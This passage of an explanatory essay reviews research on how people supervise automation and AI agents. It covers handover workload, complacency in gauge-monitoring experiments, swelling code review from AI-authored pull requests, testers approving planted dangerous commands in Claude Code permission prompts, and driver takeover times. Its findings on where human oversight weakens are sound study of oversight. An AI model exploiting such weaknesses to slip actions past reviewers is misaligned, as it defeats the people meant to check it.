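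Drivers also scored best on the CD task when the automation took over for them, which is consistent with their questionnaire answers. But the road was empty and the automation never made a mistake, so drivers could safely ignore it. With a half-trained agent, looking away for ten seconds would be less safe, and perhaps less restful.

### Brain signals as a trigger

A person can be overloaded even while looking at the right screen, which eye tracking may not reveal. Aricò and colleagues used EEG to detect overload in twelve student air traffic controllers who were close to finishing their training. The program first learned what each student's brain signals looked like in an easy and a hard three-minute exercise. It then calculated a workload index, averaged over 30 seconds, during two 15-minute traffic scenarios. In one scenario, four aids switched on when the index rose above the student's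 threshold, and in the other they stayed off. The aids hid non-critical alarms and irrelevant aircraft, highlighted the aircraft that was calling, and made collision warnings more noticeable.

In the hard part of the scenario, the EEG index was lower when the aids were available (p = 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the aids had no effect). The students also responded faster (p = 0.045). Their NASA-TLX ratings were lower with the aids, but not significantly at the usual 5% cutoff (p = 0.068), although Aricò and colleagues describe the ratings as confirming the result. The questionnaire covered the whole scenario, including the easy part where the aids should have done little, so it may not have been sensitive enough. None of the three results is strong, because the study had only twelve students and several tests were near the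 cutoff.

The experiment compared EEG-triggered aids with no aids. It had no third scenario in which the aids were always on or came on at random, so we can't tell whether the EEG trigger was responsible for the benefit. The aids also changed only the display, and the students kept every subtask.

Aricò and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory experiment that did involve a handover. Freeman and colleagues used EEG to switch the NASA battery's cursor between manual and automatic control. Both the brain signals and the operators' ratings indicated lower workload when the automation was on. This resembles the cursor example, except that the automatic mode didn't have to learn.

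Body sensors are awkward in many workplaces. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) suggest estimating workload from the surroundings instead. On a submarine, their rules would rate workload as high at periscope depth, for example, or when the crew is tracking more than 15 contacts. The program would then hold back low-value security alerts. They have not tested whether these workload estimates predict how well people review alerts, and they call the idea a hypothesis.

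When to automate a subtask and how much of it to automate are separate decisions. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, studied the two together in a simulated control task. Designers use intermediate levels of automation mainly to keep the operator involved and aware of the situation, and they move control back and forth over time mainly to manage workload. Operators in the experiment were more aware of the situation when the computer helped with decisions than when it took over monitoring or carrying out actions. An allocation that is good for workload may therefore not be the best for awareness.

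### Weighing relief against the cost of switching

A gate that reacts to every rise in workload could add to it, because each reallocation of tasks takes some attention. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams* (Giele, Mioch and colleagues, 2015) uses one formula to estimate the operator's load from how much of the time they are occupied, how often they switch between tasks and how demanding the thinking is. It classes certain combinations of these as problem states, such as overload, underload or "cognitive lock-up", in which a person gets stuck on one task and neglects the others.

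Each possible allocation gets a load score and a switching score, both between 0 and 1, and the program chooses the allocation with the highest average:

$$U = \frac{\text{load score} + \text{switching score}}{2}.$$

The load score is 1 if the operator is not in a problem state. In overload or underload, it starts at 0.5 and falls to 0, which takes five minutes in overload and 15 in underload. The switching score for a task is 1 if nothing changes, 0.5 if the robot does more of it, 0.2 if the robot does less, and 0 if the task is completely new to the operator. A change within the last five minutes lowers the score for another change by up to 0.25.

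Suppose an operator has a single task and no recent changes, and a change would end the problem state. If the operator is overloaded, keeping the task and giving more of it to the robot both score 0.75 at first, from $(0.5+1)/2$ and $(1+0.5)/2$ respectively. The load score starts to fall straight away, so the robot takes over almost immediately. If the operator is underloaded, taking work back scores only $(1+0.2)/2 = 0.6$. Doing nothing starts at 0.75 and takes nine minutes to fall to 0.6, so the model waits that long before returning work to the operator. This difference in timing seems reasonable if returning work to the operator takes more effort than giving it to the robot.

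Giele and colleagues tried the model on 13 people, who explored a damaged virtual building with a robot and marked victims and obstacles on a map. The model's predictions correlated modestly with the changes after a reallocation in how occupied people were (0.43) and how demanding their thinking was (0.32). The predictions accounted for about 18% of the variation in the first measure. For switching between tasks, the correlation was 0.29 and could have been due to chance.

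The participants were neutral about the timing of the changes (2.65 out of 5) and mostly thought the choices were inappropriate (2.10). They found it hard to trust the model and disliked having no control over the allocation. The experiment didn't include a fixed allocation for comparison, so it can't show whether the model lowered anyone's workload overall. The formula also has no term for how well the robot can do the task, which Giele and colleagues later suggested adding. Without that term, a gate could hand the cursor from an overloaded operator to an agent that can't steer.

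### When the agents write and people review

The largest recent record of what happens to the remaining work comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are added to the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

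By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and it had labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. AI tools did much of the extra reviewing. The share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. If that fall happened over the same period as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

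Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without a comment.

He et al. call the doubling an increase in "load", but they counted pull requests and didn't measure mental workload. Whether reviewers have more work depends on how carefully they read the changes, and those who approve them unread may have less than before. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so counting pull requests understates how much there was to read. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They may have been harder to review or just spent longer waiting.

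The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, used as a measure of quality, stayed about the same or fell slightly, although this measure would miss many defects and long-term maintenance problems. The evidence that AI raised output is fairly strong, because He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record. The figures on reviewing are weaker, because they follow one company over time, with no similar company without AI for comparison.

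In a company, the developer who uses the agent may also review other people's code. In open projects, the agent's user and the reviewer are often different people, so a handover can lower one person's workload by raising another's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed people who review AI-authored pull requests, and most reported a higher volume. About 61% considered low-effort AI submissions from newcomers at least a minor issue, including 26% who called them a major problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that this kind of pressure can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Some developers would solve the problem by removing human review. The software company StrongDM, for example, tells its agents that people must not review the code.

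### What workers report

He and colleagues measured output without asking how anyone felt. A Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey, reported in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), instead asked 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies about their experience, without measuring their output. Workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*. Workers reported higher productivity when they used up to three AI tools and much lower productivity at four or more.

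The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. People with demanding jobs may both supervise more AI and get more tired, and people who feel overwhelmed may try more tools for relief. All the answers, including those on productivity, are self-reported, and respondents answered only once rather than before and after a handover.

According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. The question included the cause, so respondents had to judge what caused their fatigue as well as report it. The figure also counts anyone who had ever experienced this, so it doesn't measure how often it happens.

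Still, the survey is consistent with the idea that workload depends more on the work left to the operator than on the number of subtasks handed over. An experiment could test this by giving similar workers the same agent, randomly assigning how much of its output they have to check, and measuring their performance on a second task as well as their workload ratings.

### Three possible outcomes

Workload is most likely to fall when the subtask is routine, the agent is reliable and the operator doesn't have to check it much. According to Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why*, workers in the BCG survey who used AI to spend less time on repetitive work reported less burnout. This is also a correlation, and burnout is a response to long-term stress rather than a measure of workload, but the finding is consistent with the driving experiment. With the times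 used earlier, an operator with one agent would spend 20% of their time on a subtask that used to take all of it.

If the operator has to watch the agent, their workload may fall less and also become a different kind of work. Suppose monitoring takes half of the operator's attention during the 12 minutes of neglect time. The subtask then takes $(3 + 0.5 \times 12)/15 = 60\%$ of their capacity, most of it for watching rather than steering. Whether that feels easier depends on their other tasks. It would suit someone who mainly handles radio messages better than someone who mainly reads gauges.

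New work can also fill the freed time. In 2005, *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, by Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, described a trend towards using the time freed by more autonomous robots to manage more robots. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study of a 200-person US technology firm by a team led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. It found that AI tools increased employees' workload and blurred the line between work and the rest of their lives. At the company in He and colleagues' study, developers' active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Some of this increase may come from the counting method, since every extra pull request leaves another timestamp, but there is no sign in these figures that developers used the time saved to rest.

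A better agent makes adding work more tempting. If training doubles the neglect time from 12 minutes to 24, an operator with one agent spends 11% of their time on it instead of 20%. The same improvement raises the formula's limit from five agents to nine, and an operator who takes on all nine is as busy as they were with five.

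## What happens to the operator's attention after turning to another task?

The more work an operator takes on after a handover, the less attention they have left for the agent. In 1972, the three men in the cockpit of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were so absorbed in a faulty light bulb that none of them noticed the aircraft descending, although the autopilot was supposed to be holding its altitude. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) cites the crash that followed in Florida as a loss of situation awareness.

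Experimenters can measure how often operators miss failures by planting failures in a simulated task and counting how many the operator catches. They can't learn this from accidents, because most missed failures do no harm and nobody records them.

### Constant and variable reliability

The best-known experiments of this kind used the NASA battery but reversed the roles in the cursor example, so that participants steered the cursor and managed the fuel while a computer monitored the gauges. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first experiment, which tested 24 adults.

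Each ten-minute block contained 16 gauge faults. When the computer detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice the stray pointer and press a key. After that, the program reset the gauge anyway, so a participant could easily miss a fault and never find out.

For half the participants, the computer consistently caught either 14 out of 16 faults (87.5%) or 9 out of 16 (56.25%). For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, but warned them that the computer wasn't completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

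Both groups had caught most faults during practice, when they watched the gauges themselves. In the first block with the computer, their detection rates did not differ significantly. From the second block on, the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of the computer's failures, and its detection rate was above 80% after the fourth block. The constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped detecting faults. The constant-reliability group's rate then rose, but remained below the other group's.

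The variable-reliability group did this without responding more slowly, and it did about as well as the constant-reliability group on its other tasks, steering and fuel management. The number of failures doesn't explain the difference, because people in the constant-reliability group who faced two failures per block caught about the same share as those who faced seven.

Parasuraman and his colleagues explained the result with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form an early impression of how a device behaves, and if it keeps behaving that way, they stop questioning the impression. An operator never settles on an impression of a computer whose reliability keeps changing.

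A learning agent's reliability changes too, but often over weeks rather than every ten minutes. It may look constant during one shift, so its operator could easily end up like the constant-reliability group. The agent would probably also fail much less often than the computer in this experiment. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could be a problem even with automation that is 99% reliable or better, but the experiment didn't test reliability above 87.5%.

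### How the other tasks compete for attention

In the second 1993 experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they detected the computer's failures very efficiently whether its reliability was constant or variable. The faults were therefore visible enough, and detection was low only when participants had other work to do.

Another experiment in the 1992 report is closer to the cursor example. The computer took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time, and its performance occasionally slipped, for example by letting the cursor drift slowly off target. Participants later reported noticing 50% of the slips in steering, 40% of those in watching the gauges and 25% of those in managing the fuel. These figures are rough, because each comes from six people recalling what they had seen. But participants did use their spare attention. They caught more gauge faults while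 the computer was steering, although this advantage faded as they got better at doing all three tasks by hand.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain complacency as a result of how people allocate attention. Manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and they have an advantage because neglecting them has immediate consequences. The cursor drifts away when the operator stops steering, but skipping a check on a reliable computer usually has no consequence, which makes the next check easier to skip. On this account, complacency isn't a character flaw. Researchers have found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it.

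The same account covers *automation bias*, which is relying on a decision aid instead of looking at the evidence. It leads to errors of omission, such as overlooking a real fault because no warning light came on, and errors of commission, such as "correcting" a healthy system because a light came on wrongly. Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals.

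In one study that Hinss and colleagues review, 35 minutes of continuous work made people worse at deliberately directing their attention, but they reacted as well as before to things that stood out. If this applies to supervising an agent, the operator's routine checks would get worse first, but the operator would still notice an alarm.

### Can rare checks be the right choice?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure doesn't by itself prove complacency. Checking takes time away from other work, so with a reliable machine the best strategy may be to check rarely. An operator who follows that strategy will miss some failures without being at fault. To show complacency, a researcher must establish how often the operator should have checked and that they checked less often.

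A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the operator glances at the gauges every $T$ seconds, each glance costs $c$, and each missed failure costs $m$. Failures happen at random, at an average rate of $r$ per second, and each one stays visible for $L$ seconds. If $T$ is at least $L$, the operator catches a share $L/T$ of the failures, and the average cost per second is

$$\frac{c}{T} + r\,m\left(1-\frac{L}{T}\right) = r\,m + \frac{c - r\,m\,L}{T}.$$

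If the loss from a glance is less than $r\,m\,L$, the operator should look every $L$ seconds and will catch everything, but if the loss is greater, they should never look.

In the gauge experiment, $L$ was ten seconds. At 87.5% reliability there were two failures in 600 seconds, so $rL$ was 1/30, and a glance had a one in 30 chance of finding a failure. Checking was worthwhile only if a miss was worse than 30 glances. At the lower reliability, with seven failures per block, a miss had to be worse than only about nine glances. A participant who thought a miss was as bad as 20 glances would have been right to ignore the gauges at the higher reliability, even though they would have missed every failure.

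Hinss and colleagues attribute the grounding of a passenger ship to 24 hours of complacency about its automatic navigation. The accident cost over $7 million, so independently checking the ship's position every hour would clearly have been worth the effort.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* develops a model of optimal checking for a flight simulation with one automated task. In that model, the best strategy is the same whatever the automation's reliability. The calculation above gives the same result if a miss is more than 30 times as bad as a glance, since the operator should then look every ten seconds at either reliability. When the model was applied to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing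 complacency should have made them less efficient.

The 1992 results still give some reason to think that the constant-reliability group checked too little. The variable-reliability group caught far more failures with no measurable harm to its steering or fuel management, so the extra checks seem to have interfered little with those tasks. But nobody told the participants how much a missed fault would matter, and the instruction to concentrate on the other tasks implied that it wouldn't matter much. The variable-reliability group also had an extra reason to check, because doing so helped them find out how reliable the computer currently was.

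A better test would attach a known payoff to every outcome, as Bansal and colleagues did with Marvin. Participants would lose a set amount for each miss and press a key to uncover the gauges, so the program could record each check and how long it took. The researchers could then calculate the best checking rate and vary both the failure rate and the penalty for a miss. People who check sensibly should look more often when the penalty rises, while complacent people should stay below the best rate even after they have had enough time to learn it.

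The test would also have to distinguish failing to look from failing to notice. An operator thinking about the fuel can look straight at a stray pointer without noticing it, and more frequent glances wouldn't fix that.

### Approving commands without reading them

An operator who approves an agent's actions one at a time doesn't have to remember to check, because each prompt interrupts them, but they can still approve an action without reading the prompt. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

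The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. From Anthropic's totals, we can work out how often the two agreed:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If they had reviewed everything that got past the classifier and caught commands at the same rate, the combined detection rate would have been 89.6%, barely higher than the classifier's own. They might have done better with fewer prompts to read, though.

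Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they caught about 5%, only slightly more than they would have caught by rejecting 3% of prompts at random, the usual rejection rate in Claude Code. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Hinss and colleagues describe a similar "alert fatigue" in health care, mining and construction, where people stop responding to safety alerts after seeing too many.

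Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. People who approve prompts without reading them get through more prompts, so the figure for later prompts may include more of these people. To rule this out, Anthropic would have had to place the dangerous command at a random position and compare similar testers, but it doesn't report whether it did.

The setting was also artificial. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they lost nothing by approving a dangerous command. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, reading every prompt may not have been worth the testers' effort. A developer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read. But people who know someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual, so it isn't clear which way the setting biased the result.

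Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it developed the classifier, commissioned the test and published the experiment to support making auto mode the default. It gives no false-alarm rate for either side in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. The March version's 0.4% rate of false blocks suggests that the classifier was far more selective than that, though the figure comes from different data. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a modest bias to explain, but it doesn't show how many dangerous commands developers approve in their own projects.

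### Checking the work and still missing the defect

In the gauge experiments, people with no other task caught nearly everything. This may not hold when a failure is harder to recognise than a stray pointer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people whose only task was working with a coding agent.

Each participant completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect. Automatic checks caught the visible failure but missed the silent defect. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. In one task, the program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the mistake, because the total should have been zero.

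Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the automatic checks. But in 23 cases they checked only in a general way, such as by running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code. In another five, they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. Their tests produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

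Participants were also usually confident when they had missed a defect. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had missed something. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the task where they fixed the defect. An operator's sense of having checked less carefully than usual may therefore be a better warning than a lack of confidence.

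Successes also took longer than misses, at 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect after finding it, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But participants rated their own skill, and only six were beginners and seven advanced. Each had two silent defects to find, so the beginners fixed about two of 12 and the advanced programmers about eight of 14. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

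This resembles the Claude Code data, in which knowledge of the task was associated with success. It also makes a handover risky for an operator who moves on to unfamiliar work, because an agent can write programs that its operator doesn't know how to check.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When the silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct program came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, and this second group had only six people. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.046), and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for difficulty, but they describe the result as suggestive.

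If the effect is real, each failure would do less to keep the operator alert as a learning agent improves, because the operator sees more correct results between failures.

Feedback may work better. After the first round, participants saw which of their programs were correct. In the second round, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They checked about as often, but interpreted the evidence better and seemed to choose more relevant tests. There was no group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. In the gauge experiment, by contrast, people practised for two hours without learning which faults they had missed, and the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low for as long as the computer was working.

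### Taking the work back for ten minutes

Designers can occasionally give operators the subtask back instead of telling them to pay more attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tried this in 1996, again with a computer monitoring the gauges while people steered and managed fuel. Halfway through the second of three half-hour sessions, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only the people who had been missing too many failures took over. In the comparison groups, the computer monitored the gauges throughout.

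All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then took over the gauges from the computer for ten minutes caught significantly more afterward. The improvement lasted into later blocks, when the computer was monitoring the gauges again. This makes it more promising than the brief effect of a visible failure on programmers, although the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

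The experiment doesn't show why the manual work helped. It may have reminded people what a fault looks like, or simply that the gauges still mattered. A short message could give the second reminder with much less effort, so a useful follow-up would compare such a message with manual work.

Frequent changes of control could also hurt performance. In the 1992 experiment in which the computer took over one task at a time, participants returned to manual work four times, each time after ten minutes of automation. Their performance after each return wasn't significantly worse than before. But each measurement was an average over ten minutes, which could hide poor performance in the first few seconds.

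A period of manual work also gives a learning agent new demonstrations and gives the operator practice at the subtask. The operator should take the cursor back when the radio is quiet, because in the driving experiment with the CDs, giving people the steering while they were busy removed the benefit of automation.

### A controller that measures alertness

Returning work to the operator on a fixed schedule doesn't account for whether the operator needs it. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that tries to detect this need and gives controllers more work when their vigilance is low. By contrast, Aricò and colleagues' system used EEG to give overloaded controllers more help.

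Fourteen professional air traffic controllers each supervised two simulated 45-minute periods of traffic at Munich airport. In one, the automation handled nearly everything and the controller intervened only in an emergency. In the other, a program calculated a vigilance score from the controller's brain signals and adjusted the automation every five minutes. If vigilance had mostly been low, controllers had to accept each arriving aircraft by hand and resolve conflicts themselves. The display also showed them questions about the traffic and used eye-tracker data to highlight aircraft they hadn't looked at for a while. If vigilance had been high, the automation took over again.

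The average vigilance score fell by 49.9% between the first and last five minutes with full automation, and by 21.4% with the adaptive version. Controllers spent 60% of the time in the low-vigilance state with full automation and 39% with the adaptive version. They also looked at new aircraft sooner with the adaptive version. They rated their workload slightly higher with it, at 43 compared with 38, but the difference wasn't significant.

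These results are weaker than they look, partly because the score that triggered the changes was also the main measure of success. To calibrate it, the researchers recorded 15 minutes of monotonous supervision and assumed that each controller was vigilant in the first five minutes and not in the last five. The score may therefore partly measure how busy someone is, and the adaptive version made people busier by design. Controllers who have to accept each new aircraft by hand will also look at it sooner, whether or not they are more alert.

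The study did not measure whether controllers handled the traffic better or caught more failures, because the automation left them so little to do. It also had no condition in which the automation changed at random. Di Flumeri and colleagues suggest adding one in a follow-up, since it would show whether the brain signals add any benefit beyond that of a simple change of routine. Four authors worked for the company BrainSigns, and the method for estimating mental states is patented.

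The controllers in this study had only one task, and the risk was that they would stop paying attention to it. An operator who has handed over the cursor and is busy with the radio, however, may have a high vigilance score and still not have looked at the cursor for two minutes. A gate for that situation would need to track what the operator is attending to as well as how alert they are.

An eye tracker could sound a tone when the operator has not looked at the tracking window for too long. That would help if the failure is easy to see, but it may not help much with code. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded participants' gaze and heart rate, and neither reliably distinguished the people who found a silent defect from those who missed it.

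## What happens when the work has to come back to the operator?

A tone can bring the operator's eyes back to the tracking window. The operator then has to steer a cursor they may not have touched for an hour, with a radio message half finished. Whether they succeed depends on how long the handback takes and how quickly the cursor drifts out of its box.

### The steps of a handback

Suppose the drift speeds up while the operator is retuning the radio, and the agent starts to lose the cursor. The operator first has to notice, and without an alarm they won't until they next glance at the tracking window, which may be a minute later. An alarm is faster, but only if the agent or the gate detects the trouble in time.

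Next, the operator has to leave the radio, and people perform worse just after switching tasks. In most of the experiments on this effect that Hinss and colleagues review, it grew as people tired over one to three hours, although one found no increase. People switched more easily when they were cued to switch or had time to prepare. The operator also has to remember the unfinished frequency or look it up again later.

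The third step is to rebuild situation awareness. The operator can see at a glance where the cursor is, but needs longer to see how fast it is moving, and longer still to work out why. A good agent can make this harder, because its corrections may keep the cursor near the centre until the drift becomes too strong for the agent to correct.

Then the operator has to choose an action. This is easy with the cursor, but a driver may have to decide between braking and changing lanes, and a programmer between repairing the agent's code and discarding it. Finally, the operator has to carry out the action well. If they push the stick as hard as they did when the drift was slow, the cursor may still leave its box.

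These steps overlap, since a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is wrong. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on handbacks in partly automated cars. It cites studies in which the time drivers needed to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed between situations, which suggests that the mental steps account for most of the variation in handback time.

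### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, argued in 1983 that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers leave the operator with whatever they can't automate, including responding to rare failures. The operator now spends everyday work on tiring monitoring and no longer practises the skills needed to respond to those failures. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than manual operators.

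Her argument becomes stronger as an agent learns. If the cursor agent fails in one minute out of ten, the operator has to take over about six times an hour. If training reduces this to one minute in a thousand, the operator has to take over about once every 17 hours. Operators then handle far fewer failures, but they have had less recent practice when one occurs.

People who have stopped controlling a system perform worse when they suddenly have to control it again, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*. They may have lost situation awareness, which can happen within minutes, or skill, which probably takes much longer. A glance at a good display can restore some of the awareness but not the skill.

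### More automation, worse recovery

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if the computer did more of the work at a given stage, or if it also took over later stages, such as choosing an action rather than only analysing information. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

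| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to hurt once it failed. The workload result narrowly missed the usual 5% cutoff for significance, and in two experiments workload rose strongly with automation. The correlations are also based only on ranks, so they measure how consistent a pattern was, not how large it was in seconds or errors.

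Onnasch and colleagues found a sharper trade-off in six experiments where the computer went from analysing information to choosing actions, with a correlation of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. They advise keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions if a bad handback would be serious. But judging by their results for individual experiments, only two of the six measured manual performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is weak evidence for such specific advice.

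Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict how people will perform with complex technology. They think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so researchers should base design principles on observations of complex work. Most of the 18 experiments did use students, but the same trade-off appeared with both students and experts, as far as so few experiments could show.

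### How quickly drivers respond

Driving researchers have timed more handbacks than anyone else. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from the car's request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The mean was 2.72 seconds overall, but it ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds for particular groups and conditions.

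The table gives the average change in takeover time when researchers compared two conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Doing a hands-free visual task, compared with no other task | +0.29 s |
| Having more time before the automation reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
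| Getting a takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Getting a sound or vibration, compared with only a visual request | −1.41 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |

The last two rows come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less certain than the others.

Holding something delayed drivers more than looking at something did. A driver with a phone has to put it down or steer with one hand, while a driver watching a fixed screen only has to look up. The operator of the cursor, with a hand on the radio controls, is probably somewhere between the two. A visual task delayed drivers' first response only slightly, but that doesn't show that they regained awareness almost as quickly as they would have without the task. They may have braked before they understood what was happening.

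Drivers also took longer to take over when the car gave them more time. In one study with a 60-second countdown, they took over after 19.8 seconds on average. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how urgent the situation seems, and a long one doesn't necessarily mean that the driver couldn't have taken over sooner.

These results come almost entirely from driving simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. That makes 2.72 seconds a poor number to design for, but it doesn't show that simulators exaggerate takeover times, because the drivers and situations may have been quite different.

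The average takeover time would be a poor target even if it were exact. Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the 2019 analysis, note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages they collected, and that collisions are outliers. Liang and colleagues also found that takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. If a car allows only the average time, many drivers will still be getting ready when that time runs out.

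### A first response is not yet good control

Researchers commonly record a takeover when the steering wheel has turned by more than two degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10% of its travel. A driver can do either without having the car under control, so someone who quickly jerks the wheel towards the wrong lane would still have a short takeover time.

*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured how long drivers took to press a takeover button, and how long they then took to regain control of the vehicle, in 540 takeovers. They pressed the button after 3.12 seconds on average, and always within 5.55 seconds. Regaining control took another 3.89 seconds on average. Some drivers had control almost immediately, while the slowest took 21.2 seconds.

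A complete handback therefore took about seven seconds on average, and more than half of that came after the first response. At 100 km/h, a car covers almost 200 metres in seven seconds. The time after the first response also varied much more between takeovers, so a designer who measured only the time to the first response would miss most of the slow takeovers.

The root-mean-square error from the NASA battery could measure the same thing for the cursor. An experimenter could record when the operator first moves the stick and how long the cursor then takes to settle as close to the centre as it normally does under manual control.

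### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. One operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data and an inward-facing camera.

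| Time before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Changes the classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
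| About 1 s | Braking still suppressed | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages | Starts to steer left |
| 0.7 s after impact | Disengaged | Brakes |

Each time the classification changed, the program discarded its record of where the pedestrian had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, either stationary or moving along the next lane, and couldn't predict that she would walk in front of the car.

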